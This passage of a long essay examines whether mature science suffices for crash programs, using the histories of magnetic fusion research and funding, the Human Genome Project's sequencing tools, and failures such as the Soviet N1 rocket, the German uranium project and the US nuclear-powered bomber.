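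An easier milestone is breakeven, when fusion releases as much power as the heating systems put into the plasma. Physicists call the ratio of these powers *Q*, so breakeven is *Q* = 1. A tokamak needs a triple product of about 10²¹ to reach it, according to Wurzel and Hsu (2025) in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. They warn that a longer confinement time can make up for low density, but nothing can make up for too low a temperature.

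Lawson could calculate a target because the nuclear physics was largely settled. Physicists had measured the reaction rates, and the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1952. But nobody could calculate the confinement time a given machine would achieve.

### How fast the heat escapes

In the simplest theory, called classical diffusion, a nucleus stays on its magnetic field line until it collides with another nucleus, then moves sideways by about the width of its spiral. Experiments suggested that plasma leaked out much faster. The physicist David Bohm had studied plasmas during the Second World War, for the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, and proposed a rule that fitted the heavy losses from those plasmas.

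Consider a plasma 1 meter in radius at 10 keV, with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter in a field of 5 tesla. It needs to hold its heat for about 3 seconds to reach the target. A deuterium nucleus spirals in circles about 3 millimeters in radius and undergoes about 60 effective collisions per second. The rate at which heat spreads, *D*, is then

- classical: 0.003² × 60 ≈ 0.00054 square meters per second
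- Bohm: 10,000 / (16 × 5) = 125 square meters per second

In a long cylinder the heat escapes in roughly (radius)² / (5.8 × *D*).

| | Classical diffusion | Bohm diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement time | About 5 minutes | 1.4 thousandths of a second |
| Compared with the 3 seconds needed | 100 times too long | 2,000 times too short |
| Effect of doubling the magnetic field | 4 times longer | 2 times longer |

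Small machines would work easily if the classical theory were right, but under Bohm's rule the plasma would need a radius of almost 50 meters, making fusion power hopeless in practice. The science of 1951 therefore did not establish whether fusion power was achievable. The bomb's planners had faced a much smaller uncertainty about critical mass.

### From Project Sherwood to the tokamak

In March 1951 President Juan Perón announced that Argentina had achieved controlled fusion. An essay in *Inference* lists the episode among the field's false starts. The news led the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to consider how fusion could be controlled, and he invented the stellarator. The American government began funding fusion research that year under the secret Project Sherwood. Other groups tried squeezing a plasma with its own current, or reflecting it between strong magnets at the ends of a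 tube. Plasma proved much harder to hold than physicists had hoped (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made their research public.

That January, British physicists announced that ZETA, a doughnut-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion in a hot plasma. They had detected neutrons, and the laboratory's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that the hot plasma was the source. Later measurements showed that most of the neutrons came from a few nuclei that instabilities had accelerated to high speed, while the rest of the plasma was too cold to produce many. The British withdrew the claim in May. Early on, fusion researchers could not always tell whether an experiment had worked, a problem the F-1 engineers did not have.

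For most of the 1960s, many machines lost plasma about as fast as Bohm's rule predicted. Then in 1968 a Soviet group led by Lev Artsimovich reported that its T-3 tokamak had heated electrons to about 10 million degrees and that the plasma had held its energy more than ten times as long as Bohm's rule predicted. Western physicists doubted the temperature, which the group had inferred indirectly, so Artsimovich invited a British team to check it. In 1969 the team brought a laser to Moscow, shone it through the plasma, and measured how much the moving electrons spread the wavelengths of the scattered light. The measurements confirmed the Soviet figure, and Princeton soon converted its largest stellarator into a tokamak.

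No one could have scheduled this result. It came from one of several lines of research in different countries. American fusion spending was then about $30 million a year, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. By 1982 the budget was $451 million. Much of the money came after the evidence that confinement could be better than Bohm's rule predicted, although the oil crisis of the 1970s was also a reason for the increase.

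### H-mode and the large tokamaks

When physicists heated the plasma in a tokamak more strongly, it lost energy faster, so part of the extra heating was wasted. In 1982 Friedrich Wagner and his colleagues at the ASDEX tokamak in Germany found that above a certain heating power, the plasma suddenly switched to a state that held its energy about twice as long. They called it H-mode, for high confinement. No theory had predicted it, and physicists still do not fully understand what causes the switch, but they have reproduced it in all the major tokamaks. The designers of the next large machines rely on it.

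By then two of the biggest tokamaks were nearly finished, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England. In 1994 TFTR produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from almost 40 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of about 0.27. In 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 0.67. Wurzel and Hsu find that TFTR's 1996 triple product and JET's 1997 *Q* are still the tokamak records. JET later released more energy in longer pulses, with 69 megajoules in 2023, but at a *Q* of only 0.37. Its operators did not design those experiments to maximize *Q*.

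Most of the heat loss that collisions do not explain comes from turbulence, small swirls that carry hot plasma outward. Physicists knew the basic equations but could not solve them for a whole machine. From the 1980s they simplified the equations by averaging over each particle's rapid spiral, and by the 1990s computers could simulate the swirls in three dimensions. In 1996 William Dorland and Michael Kotschenreuther used such calculations to argue that ITER, a very large tokamak that several governments were designing, would perform far worse than planned. Others replied that the predicted performance depended on the temperature at the plasma's edge, which the two had assumed rather than calculated.

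ITER's designers relied mainly on formulas, fitted to data from many smaller tokamaks, that relate confinement time to size, current and heating power. Engineers can use such formulas to predict performance without a full theory, provided a larger machine behaves like the smaller ones.

### The case that money was missing

*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the American energy research agency ERDA, compared five rates of funding. Planners warned that at the lowest rate, which paid for open-ended research, "a practical fusion power system might never be built." The other four would lead to a demonstration plant. Each annual average below is the total funding divided by the number of years from 1978 to the plant's planned opening.

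| Plan | Plant opens | Total cost (1978 dollars) | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
| Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| Accelerated | About 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

The planners expected faster work to cost slightly less in total, up to a point. Spending two-thirds more each year than the accelerated plan called for would save only about three years, presumably because engineers had to learn from each machine how to build the next.

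Congress adopted a similar goal in the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act, which President Carter signed on 7 October 1980. The act set 1990 as the deadline for an engineering test device and the turn of the century as the target for a demonstration plant. In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308* (1980), Carter cited "considerable confidence" that scientists could achieve a controlled fusion reaction. The Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

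The Act called for the fusion budget to rise by 25 percent in each of two years and double within seven, from $394 million in 1981 to $788 million in 1988, but funding fell short. GAO found that the 1983 budget was $466 million, 24 percent below the intended level. For 1988, the president asked for only $346 million. The department dropped both the engineering device and the demonstration plant. After further cuts, Congress gave fusion $225 million in 1997, roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, while even the slowest of the four plans called for $582 million that year.

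Fusion was cut along with the rest of the federal budget for energy technology, which fell by nearly 80 percent after inflation between 1978 and 1998, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation’s needs?*. The energy crisis had ended, so these cuts are poor evidence that politicians had lost faith in the science.

Stephen Dean, who led the planning group in 1976, later ran an association that promotes fusion. In his 2004 history, he argues that an American tokamak proposed for the early 1990s would probably have produced a self-heating plasma if Congress had funded it. Scientific American's *Fusion Energy Needs Continued U.S. Leadership to Secure Our Energy Future* makes a similar case today, calling federal spending of about $800 million a year inadequate and citing a proposal for $10 billion by 2030.

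### What the record can decide

If fusion research mainly lacked money, the machines that governments did fund should have performed roughly as expected. If it lacked scientific knowledge, they should have fallen short, and important advances should have come as surprises.

Two results do not fit the view that fusion lacked only money. The government built TFTR, and in 1983 the Department of Energy expected it to reach breakeven in 1986. It never did, mainly because confinement was worse than its designers had hoped. The second result comes from laser fusion, in which lasers compress a pellet of fuel. Defense budgets funded this research much more generously than magnetic fusion, and in 2004 Dean reported that the National Ignition Facility in California was aiming to ignite a pellet around 2010. In December 2022, about twelve years late, it first got more energy from a pellet than its lasers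 delivered.

The 1976 planners thought the schedule depended on physics results as well as money. They still needed results in four areas: how confinement changes with size and temperature, how to keep impurities out, how much pressure a magnetic field can hold, and how a burning plasma behaves. Even with the aggressive plan's budget, they thought the results could move the opening of a tokamak plant to 1995 or 2005. If the results were poor enough, they would reconsider the tokamak and set no date. People who use the funding curves to argue that a lack of money alone delayed fusion usually leave out these conditions.

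Early money could also have been misspent. Under the aggressive plan's timetable, engineers would have chosen a large tokamak in 1979 and finished it in 1985. They would have fixed its size before anyone discovered H-mode, and before physicists had good data on how strong heating harms confinement. Such a machine might well have disappointed, much as a uranium factory designed in 1940 for a one-kilogram bomb would have, but it would have exposed the problem several years sooner.

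The evidence that a lack of money held fusion back is stronger from the 1990s on. By then physicists could estimate how large a tokamak had to be, but no government built one of that size. The tokamak records for triple product and *Q* have stood for almost thirty years, largely because nobody has finished a machine designed to beat them. Lack of funding also left some gaps in the science. The Department of Energy halted construction of a facility for testing materials under intense neutron bombardment. Its research director told GAO that the facility could have supplied the necessary data in three to five years, and that a smaller existing machine would need 500 to 2,000 years.

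The two explanations therefore probably apply to different periods. Gaps in scientific knowledge better explain why there was no power plant by 1990, while insufficient funding explains much of the delay since then. The record cannot show when a fully funded program would have succeeded, because nobody has yet operated a magnetically confined plasma that mostly heats itself.

Fusion is also weak evidence about crash programs, since no government ever ran one for fusion. The American fusion budget in 1983 was about 0.013 percent of GDP, around a thirtieth of the peak share of Apollo or the Manhattan Project. Even the "maximum effective effort" would have taken only about a sixth of that peak share. At most, fusion shows that a steady program with immature science can make great progress and still miss its goal. Fusion power in the laboratory rose about 100-million-fold in the two decades to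 the mid-1990s, according to Nuclear News (2002).

### The machines of 2026

ITER, under construction in southern France, is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, or *Q* = 10. By October 2026 its builders had installed six of the nine modules that form the core and expected to place the last in mid-2027. According to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*, research is due to start in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039, four years later than managers planned in 2016. Part of the delay came from manufacturing rather than plasma physics, because the builders spent three years repairing the edges of the sections they have to weld together.

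The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a much smaller tokamak, SPARC, in Massachusetts. Its magnets use a newer superconductor that can produce a stronger field, which allows a smaller plasma. The company has raised $4 billion. In July 2026 its chief executive said SPARC was about 80 percent complete but gave no new completion date, according to Power Magazine's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*. In the company blog post *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) writes that the company expects SPARC to be the next machine to pass *Q* = 1.

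Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 66 private fusion projects and 116 public ones, and reports that in February the American company Helion reached 150 million degrees and measured deuterium-tritium fusion. That is an advance for a private company, but estimating how close a machine is to breakeven also requires its plasma density and confinement time.

Stellarators have improved since their poor results in the 1960s. Engineers used computers to shape the coils of Wendelstein 7-X, which opened in Germany in 2015, and experiments have confirmed that the design reduces losses as intended. In May 2025 the machine sustained a high triple product for 43 seconds, a record for a pulse that long, though still far below what breakeven requires. A stellarator does not need a large current in the plasma, so it can run continuously more easily than a tokamak and avoids the worst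 disruptions, which are sudden collapses that can damage a tokamak. The German company Proxima Fusion plans to build a stellarator power plant.

### Whether fusion is now an engineering problem

Reaching breakeven in a tokamak looks close to an engineering problem. SPARC is a good test of whether the science is mature, because its designers published their predictions in 2020, before building it. They predicted a *Q* of about 11 if H-mode works as it does elsewhere, and more than 2 under more cautious assumptions. A working power plant is further off. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five papers in June 2026 on the physics of ARC, its planned 400-megawatt plant, but acknowledged that some uncertainties would remain until SPARC produced data.

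Handling the exhaust is one of the hardest remaining problems. In a tokamak, escaping heat follows the field lines to metal plates and can land on a strip only millimeters to centimeters wide. Operators can add a gas such as neon, which radiates much of the heat away before it reaches the plates, but too much gas cools the plasma's core. Physicists know the basic laws and can test this method in existing machines, but they cannot reliably predict how it will work at the power of a full plant. F-1 engineers faced a similar gap with combustion, but each new fusion test machine takes years to build.

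The problem with materials is mainly a lack of test data. Fusion neutrons knock atoms in the wall out of place and create helium inside the metal, which can make it brittle. Fission reactors produce lower-energy neutrons, so they can only partly reproduce the damage. The United States halted its test facility more than forty years ago, and there is still no neutron source that can expose samples to the full dose a power plant's wall would receive. European countries plan to open one near Granada, Spain, in the 2030s.

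Fuel is also a problem, because tritium hardly occurs in nature and decays with a half-life of about 12 years. ARC would produce about 1.1 gigawatts of fusion power and burn roughly 60 kilograms of tritium in a year of continuous operation, more than most estimates of the world's civilian supply. A plant must make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons are lost, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons after absorbing one. The nuclear reactions are well known, and calculations suggest that a plant could make slightly more tritium than it burns, but no one has yet run the whole cycle of breeding, extracting and reusing tritium in a fusion machine.

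## The Human Genome Project and tools built along the way

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all three billion chemical letters of human DNA within 15 years. Casadevall and Fang count it as a success that began with settled science. They are right that the science was settled, but the tools were not ready. Laboratories had read only about 5 million letters of human DNA, less than 0.2 percent of the total, and at 1990 prices reading the rest would have cost two to five times the project's budget.

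In 1985 Robert Sinsheimer, who ran the University of California, Santa Cruz, brought biologists together to consider whether anyone could sequence the whole human genome. According to the encyclopedia entry *Human Genome Project*, the Manhattan Project inspired him. The genome project was a crash program by the standards of biology, but a mild one. Its planned budget of $200 million a year was about 3 percent of federal spending on biological research, according to the National Research Council's *Mapping and Sequencing the Human Genome* (1988). As a share of GDP, that was roughly a hundredth of what the bomb took at its peak.

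### The chemistry of reading DNA

DNA is a long chain of four kinds of units called bases, abbreviated A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding the order of the bases. Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge, England, published the most widely used method in 1977.

1. Mix a single strand of DNA with an enzyme that copies it and a supply of the four bases.
2. Add a little of an altered A, which can join a growing copy but stops anything from joining after it. Different copies stop at different As, so the tube fills with fragments of many lengths, each ending in an A.
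3. Do the same in three more tubes with altered versions of C, G and T.
4. Use an electric field to pull the fragments through a gel. Shorter ones move faster, so the gel sorts them by length. Noting which tube each fragment came from, from shortest to longest, gives the order of the bases.

One pass through a gel could read only 250 to 500 bases. Covering the genome three times to catch errors would have taken at least 18 million passes.

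### The job at 1990 prices

In 1988 the National Research Council estimated that a skilled worker could finish 50,000 to 100,000 bases a year, at $1 to $2 each. Even at the faster rate, which no laboratory had sustained, the human genome would take 30,000 person-years and $3 billion. In 1990 the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, the two agencies in charge, published their first joint plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, which put the cost at $2 to $5 per finished base in experienced laboratories. Other estimates of the starting price run as high as $10, the figure in *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*. These estimates covered different things, so the higher figures probably don't mean that sequencing had become more expensive.

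Sequencing alone would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion at $2 to $5 a base. The budget was $3 billion over 15 years, and it also had to pay for maps, training and the genomes of other species. If the agencies had spent the full $200 million a year on sequencing at those prices, they would have bought 40 to 100 million bases a year and finished in 30 to 75 years.

The National Research Council therefore advised against starting large-scale sequencing. It recommended pilot projects of about a million bases and research to improve speed or cost five- to tenfold at each step. NIH and DOE turned this advice into a rule that nobody would sequence a whole human chromosome until the cost fell below 50 cents a base. The last two columns below show what three billion bases would have required at each stage.

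| Stage | Cost per finished base | Yearly capacity (bases) | Total cost | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1990 | $2 to $5 | About 500,000 per person and machine, from prepared DNA | $6–15 billion | 6,000 machine-years |
| Target for 1998, set in 1993 | $0.50 | 50 million | $1.5 billion | 60 years |
| Achieved by October 1998 | About $0.50 | 90 million | $1.5 billion | 33 years |
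| Target for 2003, set in 1998 | $0.25 or less | 500 million | $0.75 billion | 6 years |
| Achieved by November 2002 | Under $0.09 | Over 1.4 billion | Under $0.27 billion | About 2 years |

In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1993), Collins and Galas expected sequencing to cost 50 cents a base by 1996, as planned, but warned that it would still be too slow. They wanted $100 million a year for sequencing technology. The project's whole American budget that year was $171 million, 22 percent less than planners had said it needed. Money was not the only constraint. The agencies had hoped to support 600 trainees a year, but universities could not train that many people in the required mix of disciplines.

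### Maps first

While sequencing was expensive, the project concentrated on maps, which show where landmarks lie along each chromosome. A genetic map estimates the distance between two landmarks from how often parents pass them on together. A physical map measures the distance in bases. By October 1998 researchers had placed 52,000 landmarks on the physical map, against a goal of 30,000. Scientists looking for disease genes could use the maps immediately, so the money spent on them would not have been wasted even if sequencing had stayed expensive.

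Sequencing also required large pieces of human DNA that laboratories could store and copy. In 1990 the standard carrier held about 40,000 bases. Yeast cells could hold much longer pieces, but often lost parts of them or joined pieces from different parts of the genome. In 1992 researchers at the California Institute of Technology introduced bacterial artificial chromosomes, which carry 100,000 to 200,000 bases and which bacteria copy reliably. The 1990 plan had not included them, but they became the basis of the public project's method. Teams used the maps to choose a set of overlapping pieces that covered each chromosome, then sequenced the pieces one at a time.

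Teams practiced on smaller genomes. They released the yeast sequence, about 12 million bases long, in 1996 and a worm sequence, about 100 million bases long, in 1998. They used each one to test whether the methods still worked at a larger scale.

### Faster machines and software

In 1986 Leroy Hood's group built a machine that labeled DNA fragments with four fluorescent dyes, one for each base, so that a laser could read all four in a single lane of gel. Technicians still had to pour and load the gels. Later machines replaced the gels with capillaries, hair-thin tubes that they refilled automatically. A 2001 machine ran 96 capillaries at once and read about 115,000 raw bases a day, according to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*. If each base must be read ten times for finished sequence, that is about 11,500 finished bases a day, roughly six times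 the 1990 figure. The labor saved was probably just as important, because one technician could look after several machines.

Software took over another slow step. People had checked doubtful readings by eye until Phil Green's group at the University of Washington wrote a program called Phred, which gives every base a quality score:

score = −10 × log₁₀(probability that the base is wrong)

A score of 20 means a 1 in 100 chance of an error, and a score of 40 means 1 in 10,000, which was the project's standard for finished sequence. If two readings with scores of 20 agree and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is at most 1 in 10,000. A companion program, Phrap, used the scores to choose between readings where two overlapping fragments differed.

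None of this replaced Sanger's chemistry, which remained the standard for 28 years, according to *The effect of next-generation sequencing technology on complex trait research*. In 1988 experts disagreed about whether improving existing methods would be enough. The 1990 plan called this "by no means certain" and supported several alternatives, including mass spectrometry, X-ray imaging and atomic force microscopes. Of the alternatives named in the plan, only capillaries became central to the project. As with uranium separation, planners could not tell in advance which route would work, but they could afford to try several.

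### Celera and the whole-genome shotgun

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter and the company that made the leading sequencing machines announced a private competitor, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years. It planned to skip the slow work of mapping and sequencing large pieces of DNA one by one.

1. Break many copies of the whole genome into random fragments of a few standard lengths, such as 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 bases.
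2. Read about 500 bases at each end of every fragment, and record which two readings belong together.
3. Have a computer compare all the readings and join those that overlap into longer stretches.
4. Put the stretches in order using the paired readings. If one end of a 10,000-base fragment falls in one stretch and the other end in another, the two stretches must lie close together.
5. Use landmarks from existing maps to assign the ordered stretches to chromosomes.

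Because the fragments are random, some places get many readings and others none. If the readings cover the genome *c* times on average, the share they miss is about e^(−*c*), and the number of gaps is about the number of readings times e^(−*c*). With 500-base readings of a three-billion-base genome:

| Average coverage | Readings | Bases missed | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 30 million | 20 million | 200,000 |
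| 10 times | 60 million | 140,000 | 2,700 |

The formula assumes that the computer can always recognize a true overlap. But about half of human DNA consists of repeats, which are sequences that occur in many places, and some are thousands of bases long. Two readings from repeats can match perfectly and still come from different chromosomes. The public project's method reduced this problem because each reading had to fit within a known piece of 100,000 to 200,000 bases. Celera relied on its paired readings to span the repeats. Its published sequence also used the public project's data, so scientists still dispute how well Celera's method would have worked alone.

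Competition seems to have hurried the public project. In October 1998 its leaders moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003, and soon afterwards they moved the rough draft's deadline from December 2001 to spring 2000. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* linked the second change to competition from private efforts, while Francis Collins, who led the American public effort, pointed to the results of its pilot phase. Both explanations are plausible. The cost per base fell four- to tenfold in the eight years before October 1998 and more than fivefold in the next four, when laboratories were competing but also buying machines in bulk.

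### How complete the sequence was

Both sides announced drafts in June 2000. The public project declared its sequence complete in April 2003, two years ahead of the original schedule. In the National Human Genome Research Institute's announcement (NHGRI, 2003), Collins said the project had met all its goals for substantially less than the original estimates. The total was about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, only a tenth below the planned $3 billion. *Personalised Medicine* notes that this sum included maps, work on other species, ethics research and management, and that sequencing a second human genome with 2003 technology would have cost up to $50 million.

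Whether the Human Genome Project produced a "complete" sequence depends on the definition. In 1990 the agencies aimed to sequence all human DNA. By the end, the formal target was 95 percent of the gene-containing part, with no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The project beat this target by finishing 99 percent of that part, but it left about 8 percent of the whole genome unread, according to the university course notes *BSMS205 · Genetics*. Most of the missing DNA was long repeats, such as those at the centromeres, where a chromosome's two copies stay joined before a cell divides.

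More money for the machines of 2003 would have done little for these regions, because 500-base readings could not show where one repeat ended and the next began. The tools for sequencing this last 8 percent took another 19 years to mature. In 2022 an international group used new machines that read tens of thousands of bases at a time, and in some cases more than 100,000, to publish the first gapless sequence of every chromosome except the Y, which followed in 2023.

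### What the money achieved

The Human Genome Project is good evidence that science and tools can mature separately. In 1990 biologists could already calculate the size of the job and explain every step of the chemistry, so the science was mature by the definition used earlier. The tools were not mature, because the cost of sequencing had to fall at least four- to tenfold to meet the agencies' threshold of 50 cents a base. It fell more than 20-fold during the program. Requiring mature tools before starting a crash program would have excluded this project.

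Spending probably sped up the tools' development, but it is hard to say by how much. The National Research Council thought that without a special effort the sequence would not be finished within 20 years, if ever. Its committee included James Watson, who later led the project, so the forecast came partly from an advocate. The price of sequencing also kept falling after the project ended, by a factor of about 10,000 between 2004 and 2014. Front Line Genomics reports that by 2024 the manufacturer Illumina claimed it could sequence a genome for $200. Most of the cheap machines read short fragments, which researchers place by comparing them with the finished human sequence, and the American government helped pay for the later technology too. Both facts weaken the argument that waiting would have saved nearly all the money.

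The money was useful partly because everyone could see what it bought. Laboratories could compare their cost per finished base, expand the methods that lowered it and drop the rest. Quality also had to be checked, since a laboratory could lower its costs by working carelessly. The National Research Council suggested having a separate group resequence a sample, or test the DNA with enzymes that cut it only at particular sequences, to see whether the cuts fell where the reported sequence predicted. Such independent checks are much harder to devise for many questions in AI alignment.

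### The critics and the promised cures

Few of the early objections were about whether sequencing would work. Martin Rechsteiner, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution*, called the project "bad science" and "hyped science". The National Research Council answered three common complaints:

- *Most of the sequence would be useless, because 5 percent or less of human DNA codes for proteins.* The committee expected that once sequencing was cheap, reading everything would be easier than sorting out the genes first, and would reveal unknown regions that control them. Both predictions held up well. Most of the common variants that researchers have since linked to disease lie outside the coding regions.
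- *Biologists could not use so much information.* The committee accepted that the function of most genes would remain unknown for decades, but thought a full catalog would still speed up research.
- *The project would take money from other biology.* The committee asked for new funds, but could not guarantee that Congress would treat them as separate.

The more lasting complaint is that the medical benefits came slowly. NIH and DOE had written that the project would help doctors understand "and eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. In 2010, ten years after the draft, Collins acknowledged that the effect on clinical medicine had so far been modest. Diagnosis of rare diseases has since improved a great deal, but treatments have been slower to arrive.

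Biologists had known the exact fault in sickle-cell patients' hemoglobin since the 1950s but could not correct it. In 2007 and 2008, searches across the whole genome pointed to another gene, *BCL11A*, which helps switch off the form of hemoglobin that people make before birth. Doctors can now edit a patient's blood-forming cells so that the cells make this form again, and regulators first approved the treatment in 2023. The genome sequence helped researchers find the target, but the treatment also needed a gene-editing method that nobody had when the Human Genome Project ended in 2003.

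By 1990, sequencing the genome was largely an engineering problem, but treating most genetic diseases still depended on discoveries that nobody could schedule. If Congress had asked for treatments for half of the 4,000 genetic diseases by 2005, the project would have missed its goal even though it produced the same sequence.

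## Programs that failed although the science was known

One well-funded program that failed despite mature science would show that mature science does not guarantee success. The most useful failures are those where another program started with nearly the same science and succeeded, because the science cannot explain the different outcomes.

### Apollo and the Soviet lunar program

The Soviet Union never sent a cosmonaut to the Moon, although its engineers used the same laws of motion as NASA and it had more experience of spaceflight than the United States in 1961. Its probes later made the first soft landing on the Moon and took some of the measurements that Apollo needed.

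The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev approved a crewed Moon landing on 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Like Apollo, the plan relied on lunar orbit rendezvous. It used a one-person lander and a giant rocket called the N1, which Sergei Korolev, the chief spacecraft designer, had been developing for other missions. Invention & Technology's *How The Soviets Didn’t Beat Us To The Moon* reports that Khrushchev had become less enthusiastic in 1963, when Korolev estimated that a landing would cost the equivalent of $40 billion. Apollo cost about $25 billion.

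Smithsonian Magazine blames the Soviet Moon program's failure more on chaotic management, in contrast to NASA's central control, than on its late start. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, lists managerial gridlock, technical limits and shortages, and notes that participants kept returning to a clash between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading rocket engine designer. Glushko wanted to use toxic fuels that ignite on contact, while Korolev wanted kerosene and liquid oxygen. Korolev turned to an aircraft engine designer instead, and the N1's first stage ended up with 30 fairly small engines.

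The N1's small engines made combustion instability easier to avoid, but using 30 of them created another risk. If each engine has a 99 percent chance of working, all five engines on a Saturn V first stage work 95 percent of the time (0.99^5), while all 30 on an N1 work only 74 percent of the time (0.99^30). The N1 could fly with a few engines switched off, but an exploding engine could destroy its neighbors.

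NASA fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before flying it. Soviet engineers never did this with the N1, partly because a large enough test stand would have taken too much time and money to build. Some valves in the N1's engines worked only once, so engineers test-fired a sample of engines from each batch and flew others they had never tested.

| N1 launch | What went wrong |
|---|---|
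| February 1969 | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down after about 70 seconds |
| July 1969 | An engine exploded and the rocket fell back onto its launch pad |
| June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up in less than a minute |
| November 1972 | The first stage failed after 107 seconds, shortly before it had finished its work |

Moon Hoax Debunked's *The real conspiracy* (2017) puts the fuel on board the N1 in July 1969 at 2,600 tons. The 1971 failure involved a gap in knowledge, because designers had not predicted how the 30 exhaust jets would interact. But the F-1 engineers had also lacked a theory that could predict their engine's behavior, and they found the dangerous faults in ground tests.

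This pair is the best evidence that a program can have mature science and still fail, though money complicates the comparison. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) attributes the Soviet failure to both a low budget and rivalries between design bureaus. Someone who thinks mature science is sufficient "given enough money and staff" could reply that the Soviet program never had enough. The rivalries weaken that reply, because they split whatever money there was.

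### The American and German uranium projects

German chemists discovered fission, and the German Army was coordinating uranium research by September 1939. As late as February 1942, the Germans and Americans knew similar things about the bomb. A German Army report that month gave a range of 10 to 100 kilograms for the critical mass, close to the 2 to 100 kilograms given by a U.S. National Academy of Sciences committee three months earlier.

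In early 1942 the German Army concluded that fission would not contribute significantly to the war, and it gave up control of the project. Research continued on a budget of about 8 million marks (roughly $2 million), a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project cost. PBS's *Nazis and the Bomb* reports that by 1945 German scientists had enriched only small samples of uranium.

German reactor research depended on finding a good moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Fermi used graphite. In 1941 Walther Bothe measured how readily German graphite absorbed neutrons and got a discouragingly high figure. The Germans chose heavy water, in which deuterium replaces ordinary hydrogen, and their main source was a single plant in Norway. Saboteurs and bombers stopped production there in 1943, and the last German reactor, in the spring of 1945, did not sustain a chain reaction.

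Writers disagree about whether this was a scientific mistake. TheArticle's *Why did the Germans fail to build a nuclear bomb?* argues that German physicists failed because they wrongly dismissed graphite and greatly overestimated the critical mass. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) argues that Bothe's graphite contained more boron than any that Fermi considered, and really was impractical as a moderator. A boron atom absorbs slow neutrons about 200,000 times as readily as a carbon atom, so five boron atoms per million carbon atoms double the graphite's neutron losses. A summary in the physics journal EPJ links the impurity to a shortage of the raw material for pure graphite, petroleum coke, which the Americans had in abundance.

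Both accounts can be partly right. Bothe's result was roughly correct for the impure graphite he had, but treating it as a property of carbon was a scientific error. Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, soon identified the impurities, but officials judged purer graphite too expensive. An error about the critical mass is a weaker explanation, because the Army's estimate was reasonable.

The German project is poor evidence that settled science isn't enough for a crash program to succeed, because Germany never ran a crash program to build a bomb. Better graphite might have given Germany a working reactor, but it would still have needed factories on the scale of Hanford while under heavy bombing. Comparing the German and American projects does suggest that governments with similar science can make very different decisions about using it.

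### The nuclear-powered bomber

In 1946 the US Air Force began studying a nuclear-powered bomber that would stay in the air much longer than one burning ordinary fuel. Physicists knew how to run a reactor, and jet engines were already in service. General Electric's design heated air by passing it straight through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney's used liquid metal to carry the heat to the engine.

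Early reviews of nuclear-powered aircraft were favorable. In the Lexington Report of 1948, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw a "strong probability" of some form of nuclear flight, given enough money and skilled people, according to GAO. *Giving Wings To The Atom* reports that the group expected this to take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. Oak Ridge National Laboratory was optimistic even about supersonic flight in *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft* (1950).

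The main difficulty was weight. The crew needed heavy shielding from radiation, so the reactor had to be small, but it also had to run very hot to produce enough thrust. General Electric later acknowledged that flight required "vast improvements in existing technology". In 1956 designers calculated that a supersonic version built with available materials would be too heavy and could not fly fast for long enough. The government canceled it that December.

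The program's goals kept changing. GAO counts eight periods with different aims between April 1952 and March 1961, one only two months long. Contractors built $17 million worth of facilities they hardly used. In July 1959 the Pentagon's research director, Herbert York, complained that most of the money had gone into shortcuts to an early flight and little into a high-performance reactor. He thought the program was still at least four years from an aircraft that could "just barely fly".

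By January 1961, engineers had run two jet engines on the ground using only heat from a reactor. That March, Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered bomber program after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, because a militarily useful aircraft was still a "very remote" possibility. The first experimental flight alone would have cost at least another $1 billion. Missiles had taken over much of the bomber's purpose, and in 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could not name a specific military requirement for it.

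The Lexington forecast still looked fairly accurate when Kennedy cancelled the program. The extra billion would have brought total spending to about $2 billion, and General Electric was planning a flight by mid-1965, 17 years after the forecast. The forecasters seem to have judged what nuclear flight would take better than the military judged whether it would still want the aircraft.

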